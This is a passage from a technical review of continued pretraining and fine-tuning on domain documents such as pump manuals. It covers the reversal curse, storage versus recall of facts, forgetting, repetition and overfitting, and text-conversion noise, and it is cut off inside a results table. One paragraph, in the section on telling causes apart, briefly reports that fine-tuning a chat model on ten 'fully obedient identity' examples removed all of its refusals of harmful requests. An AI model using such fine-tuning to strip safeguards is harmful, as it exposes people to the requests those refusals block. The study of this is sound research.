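Another version of the model was trained on the same number of tokens, but the original documents were replaced with blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that a language model had written from them. It was worse at completing the statements, at −11.99, but answered 42.3% of the questions correctly. In a separate comparison, textbooks and blog posts worked about as well as question-and-answer pages, so the benefit seems to come mostly from training on different explanations of the same facts rather than from practice at answering. Several later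 methods of rewriting a corpus are based on this idea.

These gains are far smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% with invented people. Paraphrasing alone hardly helped either, as the original mixed with nine paraphrases gave 37.5%. A legal argument or a medical case is harder to learn than an employer's name, and the invented biographies probably exaggerate how much a team would gain from variety.

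### Facts that work in one direction

The order in which training text states a fact also limits which questions a model can answer about it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the description 50.0% of the time and the name 0.0% of the time. In that last test, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

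The next-token loss explains much of this. When a sentence names the composer before the work, the model is trained to predict the work from the composer, but not the composer from the work. Paraphrases don't help if they all keep that order, so a team that rewrites its manuals needs to vary the order as well as the wording.

Suppose a manual lists error codes in the form "E17: blocked inlet filter". Training on it gives the model practice at explaining E17, but the model may be unable to answer the reverse question of which code a blocked inlet filter triggers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, however, that some facts have no valid reverse. If the manual describes the P-40 as a centrifugal pump, a model asked to name a centrifugal pump can correctly name a different one.

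Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They could not check GPT-4's training data, so this is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare.

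Later experiments confirm the effect in newer models. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented celebrities and had it choose between the correct name and three wrong ones. Before training, it scored about as well as guessing. After fine-tuning on the facts in one direction, it scored close to zero on the reverse questions, because it chose names it had been trained to produce. When the researchers put the same facts in the prompt instead, the model answered nearly every reverse question correctly, so it could do the reasoning when the text was available.

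The failure is sometimes only partial. Lampinen and colleagues also built a connected body of knowledge about imaginary categories, in which other facts often supported the reversed one. A model fine-tuned on it answered reverse questions better than chance. Fine-tuning might similarly work better on a manual that describes the same fault in several places.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-token training left Gemma-3 4B with near 0% accuracy on reversed facts, even though its training data showed many other facts in both directions. They then hid parts of each sentence and trained an instruction-tuned version of the model to restore the full text. This version reached 45.0% on reversed facts about fictional celebrities and 16.7% on reversed comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell to zero when they never hid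 the first item in the sentence, so the model needed practice at producing that item. Its internal states suggest that it stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

### How often current models fail to recall what they have stored

The experiments described so far use facts that researchers added on purpose. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in 13 finished models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the word before the answer and asked it to continue, or added a direct question after the same text. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the order the article states the fact and two in the reverse order.

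The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first. The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring, because a model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either task but had to answer all four questions to pass the recall test. Still, recall dropped more than storage did for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Among the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones, and facts about one company's pumps are more obscure than almost anything on Wikipedia.

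Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the questions made no significant difference. This need not conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's results on invented biographies, because they varied the wording of the training text instead. A model trained on many phrasings of a fact can probably answer differently worded questions about it.

The direction of the question did matter. GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions about facts it had stored when they were asked in the original direction, and 74% when they were reversed. The gap disappeared in multiple-choice tests, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link both ways but have trouble recalling it. A simpler possibility is that the models use the listed options. When asked which band first played at a certain club, a model can recall where each listed band first played, which needs only the original direction.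 Under either explanation, multiple-choice tests can hide this problem too.

Smaller models often don't store the fact at all. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to store 23% of the facts, and the 1-billion-parameter version failed to store 85%. A team that trains a small model on its manuals therefore has to rule out a third explanation for failed answers, which is that the model never stored the fact.

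### Telling the causes apart

Suppose that a retrained model gives the wrong torque for the P-40's cover bolts. A team can choose some dozens of facts from the manual and test each in several ways. The experiments above suggest these results:

| Test | Weakened habit of answering | Fact stored out of reach | Fact not stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with the manual page in the prompt | Often wrong | Right | Right |
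| The manual's own text, cut off just before the answer | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Question without the page, after a few worked examples | Often improves | Wrong | Wrong |
| Question without the page, after short training on answers about other facts | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Every test should also be run on the original model. If it misreads the manual page as often as the retrained model does, the training did not cause the problem. If it completes the manual's sentence correctly by guessing, that fact can't be used to test memory.

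The completion test works best in two versions, one with the whole page before the gap and one with only the sentence containing it. If the model supplies "85 N·m" after the whole page but not after "Tighten the cover bolts of the P-40 pump to", it has probably linked the torque to the surrounding steps, as happened with the employers in the single biographies. Because chat models sometimes continue a text in unexpected ways, Calderon and colleagues also ask a direct question after the passage.

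Putting worked examples in the prompt is easy to try, but a poor result is only weak evidence that the model hasn't absorbed the text. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the ChemProt score was poor even with 13 examples, and several of the medical models described earlier scored lower than their original models with three. Asking the model to reason before it answers is another easy test. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored.

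The clearest way to tell the causes apart is to train the model briefly on answering questions. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then trained it for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they did this after the new training had finished. The model had kept the facts and lost only the ability to give them as answers. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a similar test on models trained on only one biography per person, and accuracy stayed near zero.

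This works only if the training and test questions are about different facts. If the team trains on one wording of the torque question and tests on another, the model may memorise "85 N·m" from the training answer.

Zheng and colleagues disrupted their model with new questions and answers, so their experiment does not show that raw text has the same effect. But a chat model can lose and regain a behavior just as quickly. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals raised the share back to about 99%. The medical models that overtook their originals after fine-tuning on exam questions fit the same pattern.

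The result can also depend on when the model is tested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented people and then on new people whose details resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts again, so it must have kept them through the collapse.

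To explain this, they built a much simpler network in which the internal code for each fact has a part common to all facts and a part of its own. The share of the common part is α. When the network trains on new facts, the hidden state h of every old fact moves approximately as follows:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here δ̄ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, averaged over the new facts. δ̄ is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together. The shift pushes the network towards the kind of answer that the new facts have, which hides the old answers but largely preserves the differences between them. The network's normalization layer keeps the hidden states at a fixed size, and this causes training to reverse the shift once the network has learned the new facts. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and cause the lasting loss of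 old answers.

When the new details resembled those of both groups, recall of both declined slowly and did not recover. A manual full of part numbers and torque values may be closer to the one-sided case, though Palit and colleagues did not train on anything similar. A single test after training cannot show whether a missing fact is gone or only hidden, so it is worth saving and testing several checkpoints.

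## Is the damage overfitting?

Sagor and colleagues suspected overfitting in their manufacturing model but did not test for it. Overfitting produces a recognisable pattern in the losses, so a team can check for it easily.

### Telling overfitting from forgetting

When a model overfits, its loss on unseen documents from the field rises. In catastrophic forgetting, that loss keeps falling, but the model gets worse at other kinds of text.

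| Loss measured on | Overfitting | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| The training documents | Falls | Falls |
| Unseen documents from the field | Falls at first, then rises | Falls |
| Text from outside the field | May rise too | Rises |

A team can measure all three after each epoch. It should hold out whole documents and keep manuals for closely related products on the same side of the split, because such manuals often share paragraphs. If the model has memorised a paragraph, it will predict a held-out copy well, which hides the overfitting. The two problems can also occur together, and neither pattern shows whether the model has become less likely to answer questions.

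The usual defence against overfitting is early stopping, which means ending training when the validation loss stops improving and keeping the best checkpoint. This doesn't protect against forgetting if the validation set contains only domain text, because the loss on that text is still falling while the model forgets.

### Nine passes through five million tokens

Suppose a company trains every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model for nine epochs on 500 manuals of 10,000 tokens each. The model processes 45 million tokens in total, but the manuals contain only 5 million, so the model has 1,600 weights for each token in them.

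In the first epoch nearly every sentence is new, so the model can predict it only from patterns shared with other text. From the second epoch on, the model can also lower the loss by memorising the sentence. For example, it may learn to assign nearly all the probability to "85" when an instruction gives the torque for a pump's cover bolts. If an unseen manual gives 60 N·m for a different pump, the probability of "60" might drop from 10% to 1%, which raises the loss on that token from 2.3 to 4.6. A larger corpus would contain many such instructions with different values, so training would push the model less towards any one of them.

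Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how this risk depends on the size of the model and the corpus. They trained hundreds of models from scratch on web text, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula adds this penalty to the loss that the same amount of fresh text would give:

$$\text{penalty} = P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

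N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens, R the number of epochs after the first, and P a constant fitted to the results. In the example, R is 8 and N/U is 1,600. Training for three epochs instead of nine would remove three-quarters of the penalty, and doubling the corpus would halve it.

The formula cannot predict how large the penalty would be for this company, because the models behind it had at most 20 parameters per unique token and started from random weights. A pretrained model already predicts text well, and further training usually changes it in small steps. With 64 sequences of 2,000 tokens in each batch, all nine epochs come to about 350 updates, so at a low learning rate the model might memorise little of the manuals.

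### How much repetition is too much

Early work on repeated text looked at models trained from scratch. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) drew 90% of their training tokens from text used once and 10% from a small sample repeated many times. Repeating the sample a few times or a very large number of times did little harm, but a range in between was damaging. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted unseen text about as well as a model half its size. They suspect that in this range the model can only just memorise the sample, and that doing so takes up much of its capacity.

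Repeated text hurt the models' ability to copy more than it hurt their overall loss. The researchers tested copying with a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which is easy to predict for a model that can copy. When only 3% of the training text was repeated, at the worst number of repetitions, some models did as badly on this test as models with a third of their parameters. Answering from a manual page in the prompt also relies on copying, so this kind of damage could affect more than the model's memory.

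Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, asked how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. They found that up to four epochs cost very little. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion tokens once. They estimated the equivalent amount of fresh text, D′, as:

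$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 15$$

By this formula, the company's nine epochs would be worth about 36 million tokens of fresh text. The value of further repetition fades quickly after about 16 epochs but never becomes negative in the formula. In the experiments, however, further repetition sometimes raised the loss, for example midway through runs of 44 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues added their penalty to account for such cases.

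The number of epochs before validation loss starts to rise differs widely among newer studies. The closest to the example in corpus size is *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), which used 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Validation loss was lowest after about five epochs. By 32 epochs, the perplexity of a 336-million-parameter model had risen from about 130 to about 2,000. Replacing random tokens in the training text made the later rise smaller but barely improved the best loss, so for that model it offered little benefit over early stopping. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the loss was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs, and larger models reached that minimum sooner than smaller ones trained on the same corpus.

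The best number of repetitions also depends on the kind of text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated text from one field up to seven times within a larger mixture of web text. About five repetitions worked best for mathematics, and fewer for medicine, code and Wikipedia. The best number was higher for fields with more predictable text, with a correlation of −0.94 between it and the lowest loss. Manuals written in set phrases could therefore perhaps be repeated more than varied prose, though the study did not test manuals.

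Models that have already finished pretraining seem to tolerate much more repetition. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued pretraining on 100 million tokens of mathematical text, mixed with general text. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose until about 50 epochs, then fell sharply as the validation loss began to rise. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning could repeat the new text up to 64 times before the model overfitted. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise found that a very small corpus can do harm if it is mixed in throughout a long pretraining run, and is better added late.

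Wang and colleagues also found that the overfitting depended on how predictable the tokens were. The loss on the more predictable half of the validation tokens stayed near zero throughout, while the loss on the least predictable quarter fell and then rose markedly. The torque values in a pump manual probably belong to that quarter, so the average loss may look acceptable when the model is already getting worse at predicting the numbers an engineer would ask about.

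### Worse after a single epoch

Repetition cannot explain every rise in validation loss. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo-1B, LLaMA-7B and three sizes of GPT-2 for one epoch on text from a single field. Before and after training, they measured perplexity on unseen text from that field. Perplexity fell for scientific fields such as nuclear physics but rose for Wikipedia subjects such as agriculture. For each model, they reported the 20 fields with the largest changes, so the typical effect was smaller.

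The Wikipedia text was more similar to the models' original training data, and greater similarity was associated with worse results. This is likely because the models had little left to learn from familiar text, so they gained too little to offset whatever the updates disrupted. Company manuals that never appeared online would be less likely to cause this problem than text copied from the web.

These results don't fit the pattern of overfitting, in which a model gets better at predicting the text it trained on. For some of the Wikipedia subjects, the researchers also tracked the loss on the first 3% of the training text, which the model had already seen in the same run. That loss rose along with the loss on unseen text.

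Much of the deterioration came from a few tokens unrelated to the subject, especially line breaks. OLMo-1B got worse at predicting these whichever field it trained on. This is strange, because the training text contained line breaks too. One possible cause is the temporary rise in loss that Gupta and colleagues saw after raising the learning rate. Öncel and colleagues used one learning rate for each model, so their results can't show whether this was the cause. They also didn't test whether the models answered questions worse.

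### New facts and early stopping

Overfitting can also appear in answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's base model PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model and counted a fact as unknown if none was right. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set and tested the model on questions about other facts.

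The model learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% under early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had memorised the whole training set. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on test facts the original model had reliably known fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

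A simple equation fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{n_{\text{known}}}{n} - 8.3\,\frac{n_{\text{unknown}}}{n}$$

Here n is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it.

Early stopping helps because the model learns the harmful examples, the unknown facts, last. When the researchers removed these facts from the training set, the early-stopped model's score barely changed, while the score of the model trained for 50 epochs improved. But unknown facts, such as the torque values, are what a company wants its model to learn. Stopping before the model learns them protects its other knowledge but defeats the purpose of the training.

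Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed high throughout, so long training alone did not cause the drop. They conclude that the model forgets known facts because similar new ones interfere with them. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions kept the drop to about 2 points while it still learned nearly all the new facts, so early stopping is not the only way to limit the harm.

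Stopping training early may not always prevent the damage. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, first taught a model the biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions about them. In one version, every training question about universities concerned people the model had never seen. Its accuracy on the universities of familiar people was 17.9%, compared with 44.2% for a model whose training questions were all about familiar people. Three epochs are a normal amount of fine-tuning, and the researchers used 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the new facts. Some of the difference may reflect less practice at recalling known universities. Adding a few known facts near the end of training reduced the harm substantially.

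All three studies trained models on questions and answers. Their results suggest that training on a manual full of new facts could damage a model's existing knowledge, but they don't show that raw text has this effect.

### Shown or only named

Even a rising validation loss doesn't prove that answers have got worse. The company in the example wants answers about its own manuals, and the validation loss measures how well the model predicts other manuals. Memorising the training text could help, if the model could use what it memorised to answer questions.

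Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on worked solutions to problems and found that test scores could improve while validation loss got worse. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 epochs on 400 solutions than after one epoch on 51,200, although its validation loss had risen substantially. Repetition helped partly by teaching the model to finish its answers, which it did 24% of the time after one epoch and about 89% after 32. But Qwen3-4B's average score peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

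Researchers sometimes infer overfitting from a falling score alone. In *MeMo* (2026), which trains models on question-answer pairs, accuracy mostly peaked at the second epoch, then stagnated and declined. The paper attributes this to overfitting and, as support, measures how repetitive the training text is. Repetitive text makes overfitting more likely, but measuring repetition can't show that overfitting happened.

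Overfitting is well established in models trained from scratch on repeated text, and Wang and colleagues demonstrated it in continued pretraining, though only after about 50 epochs. None of the studies described so far in which raw domain text led to worse answers has shown loss on unseen text from the field rising while training loss fell. The larger astronomy models and the German medical models went through their corpora once, so repeated epochs cannot explain why their answers got worse. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, perplexity on medical text kept falling while scores on medical tasks dropped, whereas overfitting would have made perplexity rise.

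## What does noise in the corpus do, and does cleaning help?

Technical documents usually reach a training corpus through software that converts scans, PDFs and web pages to plain text, and the conversion introduces errors. The documents also have faults of their own, such as repeated warnings and superseded instructions. Pan and colleagues found poor-quality text in their astronomy corpus but could not tell how much of the damage it had caused.

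### A garbled page

Suppose the pump manual gives the torque for the cover bolts as 85 N·m in an instruction and repeats it in a table. After a poor conversion, the text might look like this:

> Tighten the cover bo1ts of the P-40 pump to 35 N·m. Check the im-
> P-40 Service Manual Rev. B 37
> peller for wear. Bolt Torque Cover Flange 85 60

The next-token loss has no term for truth or layout, so training on this passage rewards the model for reproducing every fault in it.

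| Text | What went wrong | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "bo1ts" | The software read the letter l as the digit 1 | Misspelling the word |
| "35" | It read 8 as 3 | Giving the wrong torque |
| "im-", then the manual's title | A page footer landed inside a word | Breaking off an instruction to print a footer |
| "Cover Flange 85 60" | The table lost its rows | Listing torques without linking each one to its bolt |

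Text that the software converts perfectly can also be noise:

- A reference list trains the model to produce names, years and page numbers, most of which it cannot predict from the context.
- A safety warning that appears in every manual trains the model to recite the warning.
- An outdated manual trains the model to give the old torque as well as the new one.
- A passage cut off from its heading trains the model to give the P-40's torque when nothing in the text mentions the P-40.

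The misread torque would harm a user most, and it is hard to find because the sentence looks normal. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) searched a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 for symbols inside words, digits attached to letters, capitals in the middle of words and longer words without vowels. Such checks would catch "bo1ts" but miss a misread number such as "35", which contains only digits. They flagged 1.83% of words in scanned texts and 0.26% in a clean transcribed collection, so about 1.6% of the scanned words were probably corrupted. No document was mostly noise, so the cleaning removed only bad lines.

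Extracting text from PDFs that were never on paper also introduces errors. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) compared extraction programs on materials-science papers. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 5.9% for a program based on a vision model and 10.5% for an improved version of GROBID, a lighter program.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Random errors do little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, all for the same number of steps, on web text in which up to 20% of the tokens were random. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. The models barely improved at predicting the noise, since it contained almost nothing to learn. The paper warns that noise may still hurt performance on tasks, but average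 accuracy on four classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added documents with their words in random order to 670 million tokens of web text. This hurt a model with 15 million parameters, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them, perhaps because words that belong together still appeared in the same document. When they filtered the web text instead, the filtered versions gave better results with little computation, but the unfiltered text did better once models were large enough and trained for long enough. However, the strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, so filtering changed the amount of text as well as its quality. A short training run on a few manuals may be closer to the conditions in which filtering helped.

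Mohri and colleagues note that false text resembling good text could still be harmful. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied a simple case by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%, though smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 48.8%, so the model did not favour the truth. However, the correct solution was still preferred over one false rule of a different design.

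An outdated manual is wrong in a consistent way. If the corpus contains an old revision that gives 60 N·m and a new one that gives 85, the training loss does not favour the new value, and the model may prefer whichever appears more often. The simplest remedy is to remove the old revision. If it has to stay, a label might help. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk biographies of other invented people. The models stored far fewer of the useful facts, but a special token at the start of every useful document prevented much of the decline. A line such as "P-40, current revision" could serve the same purpose, though the experiment did not include contradictory documents.

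In supervised fine-tuning, false content also does more harm than untidy form. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), wrong labels on 40% of the examples reduced accuracy the most, by about 21% on average, while typing errors mostly improved it a little. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.4 on a set of hard reasoning tasks after training with 75% of its instructions garbled, and 66.8 after training with clean ones.

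### Lost tables and missing context

Poor conversion can also remove information, and training cannot recover it. *AICC* (2025) measured how closely the output of several programs matched the original web pages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For formulas, two common programs scored 0.61 and 0.68, and a newer one based on a language model scored 0.94. For code blocks, the common programs scored 0.13 and 0.06, and the newer one scored 0.91.

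Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, tested how such losses affect a model. They used three programs to extract text from the same web pages containing tables, made each version a fifth of a training corpus, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus. On questions about tables, the models scored 11.9%, 3.7% and 1.6%, compared with 1.1% for a model trained without these pages. The program used for the lowest-scoring of the three generally deleted tables, so that model learned almost nothing about them from the pages. In a separate comparison on ordinary web pages, the same three programs led to similar scores on general language tasks, between 41.2 and 42.6. A team whose torque values are mostly in tables could therefore lose them without noticing any change on a general benchmark.

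Long documents also lose context when they are split for training. Training software commonly joins all documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. A cut might separate the heading "P-40" from the instruction "Tighten the cover bolts to 85 N·m". The model is then trained to predict the torque from text that doesn't identify the pump, which makes "85" more likely for any pump.

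Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, avoided most of these cuts. They split only the documents that were too long for one sequence, then put each whole document or piece in the sequence with the least remaining space that could still hold it. This needed at most 0.01% more sequences. They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the same text with the old and new methods. The new method improved reading comprehension by 4.7% and the use of information in the prompt by 16.8%, both relative to the old scores. Statements that contradicted the supplied text or had no basis in it fell by up to 58.3%.

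A model that learned to ignore missing context may also ignore context that is present, such as a manual page in a test prompt. Many manuals are longer than one training sequence, so they have to be cut. A team can cut between sections and repeat the product name and heading at the start of each piece.

### Repeated passages

Collections of manuals contain many duplicate paragraphs because manufacturers reuse them across products. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from repetition using Hernandez and colleagues' design, again repeating 10% of the training tokens. At the most harmful number of repetitions, the loss on unseen text was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. For a 344-million-parameter model, this was equivalent to training with a third less computing power.

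That worst number fell as the number of parameters N grew:

$$R_{\text{worst}} \approx 2.31 \times 10^{10}\, N^{-0.96}$$

This gives about 150 repetitions for the 344-million-parameter model and about 7 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The second figure is only a rough guide, because it lies far outside the range the researchers tested, and they trained every model from scratch. But a paragraph could easily appear seven times in a set of manuals for related pumps.

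Removing exact copies takes little compute and has few drawbacks. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a widely used web corpus. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

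It is harder to decide whether to remove reworded copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that the larger a model is, the more it responds to two documents with the same meaning as if they were exact copies, which suggests removing reworded copies too. But in the experiments with invented people, the models could answer questions because the biographies were varied. A team that wants its model to recall torque values should probably delete the identical safety warnings and keep different explanations of the same procedure.

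### Better text in the same amount

The most direct test of text recognition in continued pretraining comes from *olmOCR* (2025), which introduces a program that converts PDFs with a vision-language model. The paper compares two versions of the same collection of academic PDFs, one converted with GROBID and cleaned further, the other converted with olmOCR. It continues the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B separately on 50 billion tokens of each version.

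The average over six benchmarks was 53.9 with the older text and 55.2 with the new. Most of this gain came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, where the score rose from 57.4 to 62.6. The MMLU score was 61.1 with both, and the score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was 29.4 with the older text and 29.1 with the new. Better conversion seems to have helped the model with language more than with facts. But none of the benchmarks tested knowledge of the papers themselves, so they could have missed improvements in what the model learned from them.

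Gains are larger in supervised fine-tuning. *DataEvolver* (2026), which presents a system for preparing training data automatically, compared fine-tuning on 1.5 million tokens of raw data with fine-tuning on the same amount of prepared data. The score on an Alpaca test was 39.3 with raw data and 52.1 with prepared. The amount of text can't explain the difference, but the comparison does not show which part of the preparation helped.

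The choice of documents can matter more than their number. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), training on 1 billion selected tokens adapted a model to medicine better than training on 10 billion tokens with general text mixed in.

Removing errors may not be enough for dense technical prose. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) reports that models trained on scientific text did no better than models trained without it, even when the text had gone through preliminary filtering. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) points to a likely reason: experts write for other experts, so they compress the steps of an argument and assume background knowledge. A paper converted without errors still has those gaps, and only rewriting can fill them.

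### Junk posts and "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested text that was poor in a different sense. They continued the pretraining of four instruction-tuned models on posts from Twitter/X, then briefly instruction-tuned each one again. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on engagement, with short, very popular posts as junk and long posts with no likes, replies or shares as the control. The second was based on quality, with GPT-4o-mini classifying superficial or sensational posts as junk and better ones as the control. The amount of text was the same for junk and control posts, about 1.2 million tokens in the engagement test.

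The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model answered with written reasoning, and on RULER, which tests the use of long prompts. The original model received the same instruction tuning and scored 77.2 on ARC-Challenge and 93.9 on RULER.

| Share of junk | Engagement: ARC | Engagement: RULER | Quality: ARC | Quality: RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
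| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When the posts were poor in quality, replacing a fifth of them with better ones removed nearly all the harm. Short, popular posts did more damage, and the damage grew steadily with their share. But the control posts in the engagement test also lowered the ARC score, from 77.2 to 72.1, so about a quarter of the total 20-point fall was not due to junk. A team that compares its trained model only with the original can easily blame the quality of its text for damage that any text of that type would do.

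After training on engagement junk, 84% of the model's failures came from answering without reasoning at all. This resembles the weakened habit of answering that Cheng and colleagues described, but it was much harder to reverse than the lost habits in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues. After instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC.

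Post length explains part of the effect. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, training on the short ones led to an ARC score 10 points lower than training on the long ones. A corpus of one-line service notes might have a similar effect, but the experiment provides little evidence about recognition errors in manuals, because the junk posts were mostly readable.

### A corpus that experts preferred

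In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim tested whether cleaning that readers judge to improve a corpus also makes it more useful to a model. They used recordings of 40 Korean conference sessions, 19 on medicine and 21 on finance. A language model turned the transcripts into question-answer pairs, and the researchers could switch two cleaning stages on or off.

Before this step, a language model compared the transcript with two other automatic transcripts of the same audio, corrected likely mistakes and applied official spellings of technical names. Afterwards, a filtering stage removed near-duplicates and pairs that made sense only to someone who had attended the session, and it rewrote or dropped pairs that an AI judge scored poorly. Including or omitting each of these two stages produced four corpora of about 2,600 to 2,770 pairs each.

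Four AI judges and six experts in the two fields rated a sample of 200 pairs from 1 to 5 without knowing which corpus each came from. To measure usefulness, the researchers gave six models with 2.4 to 9 billion parameters the three pairs closest to each test question and graded the models' answers from 0 to 1. They also counted the pairs that contained sound knowledge neither of two leading models could supply on its own.

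| | No cleaning | Transcript rewritten | Pairs filtered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges' rating | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
| Experts' rating | 3.36 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
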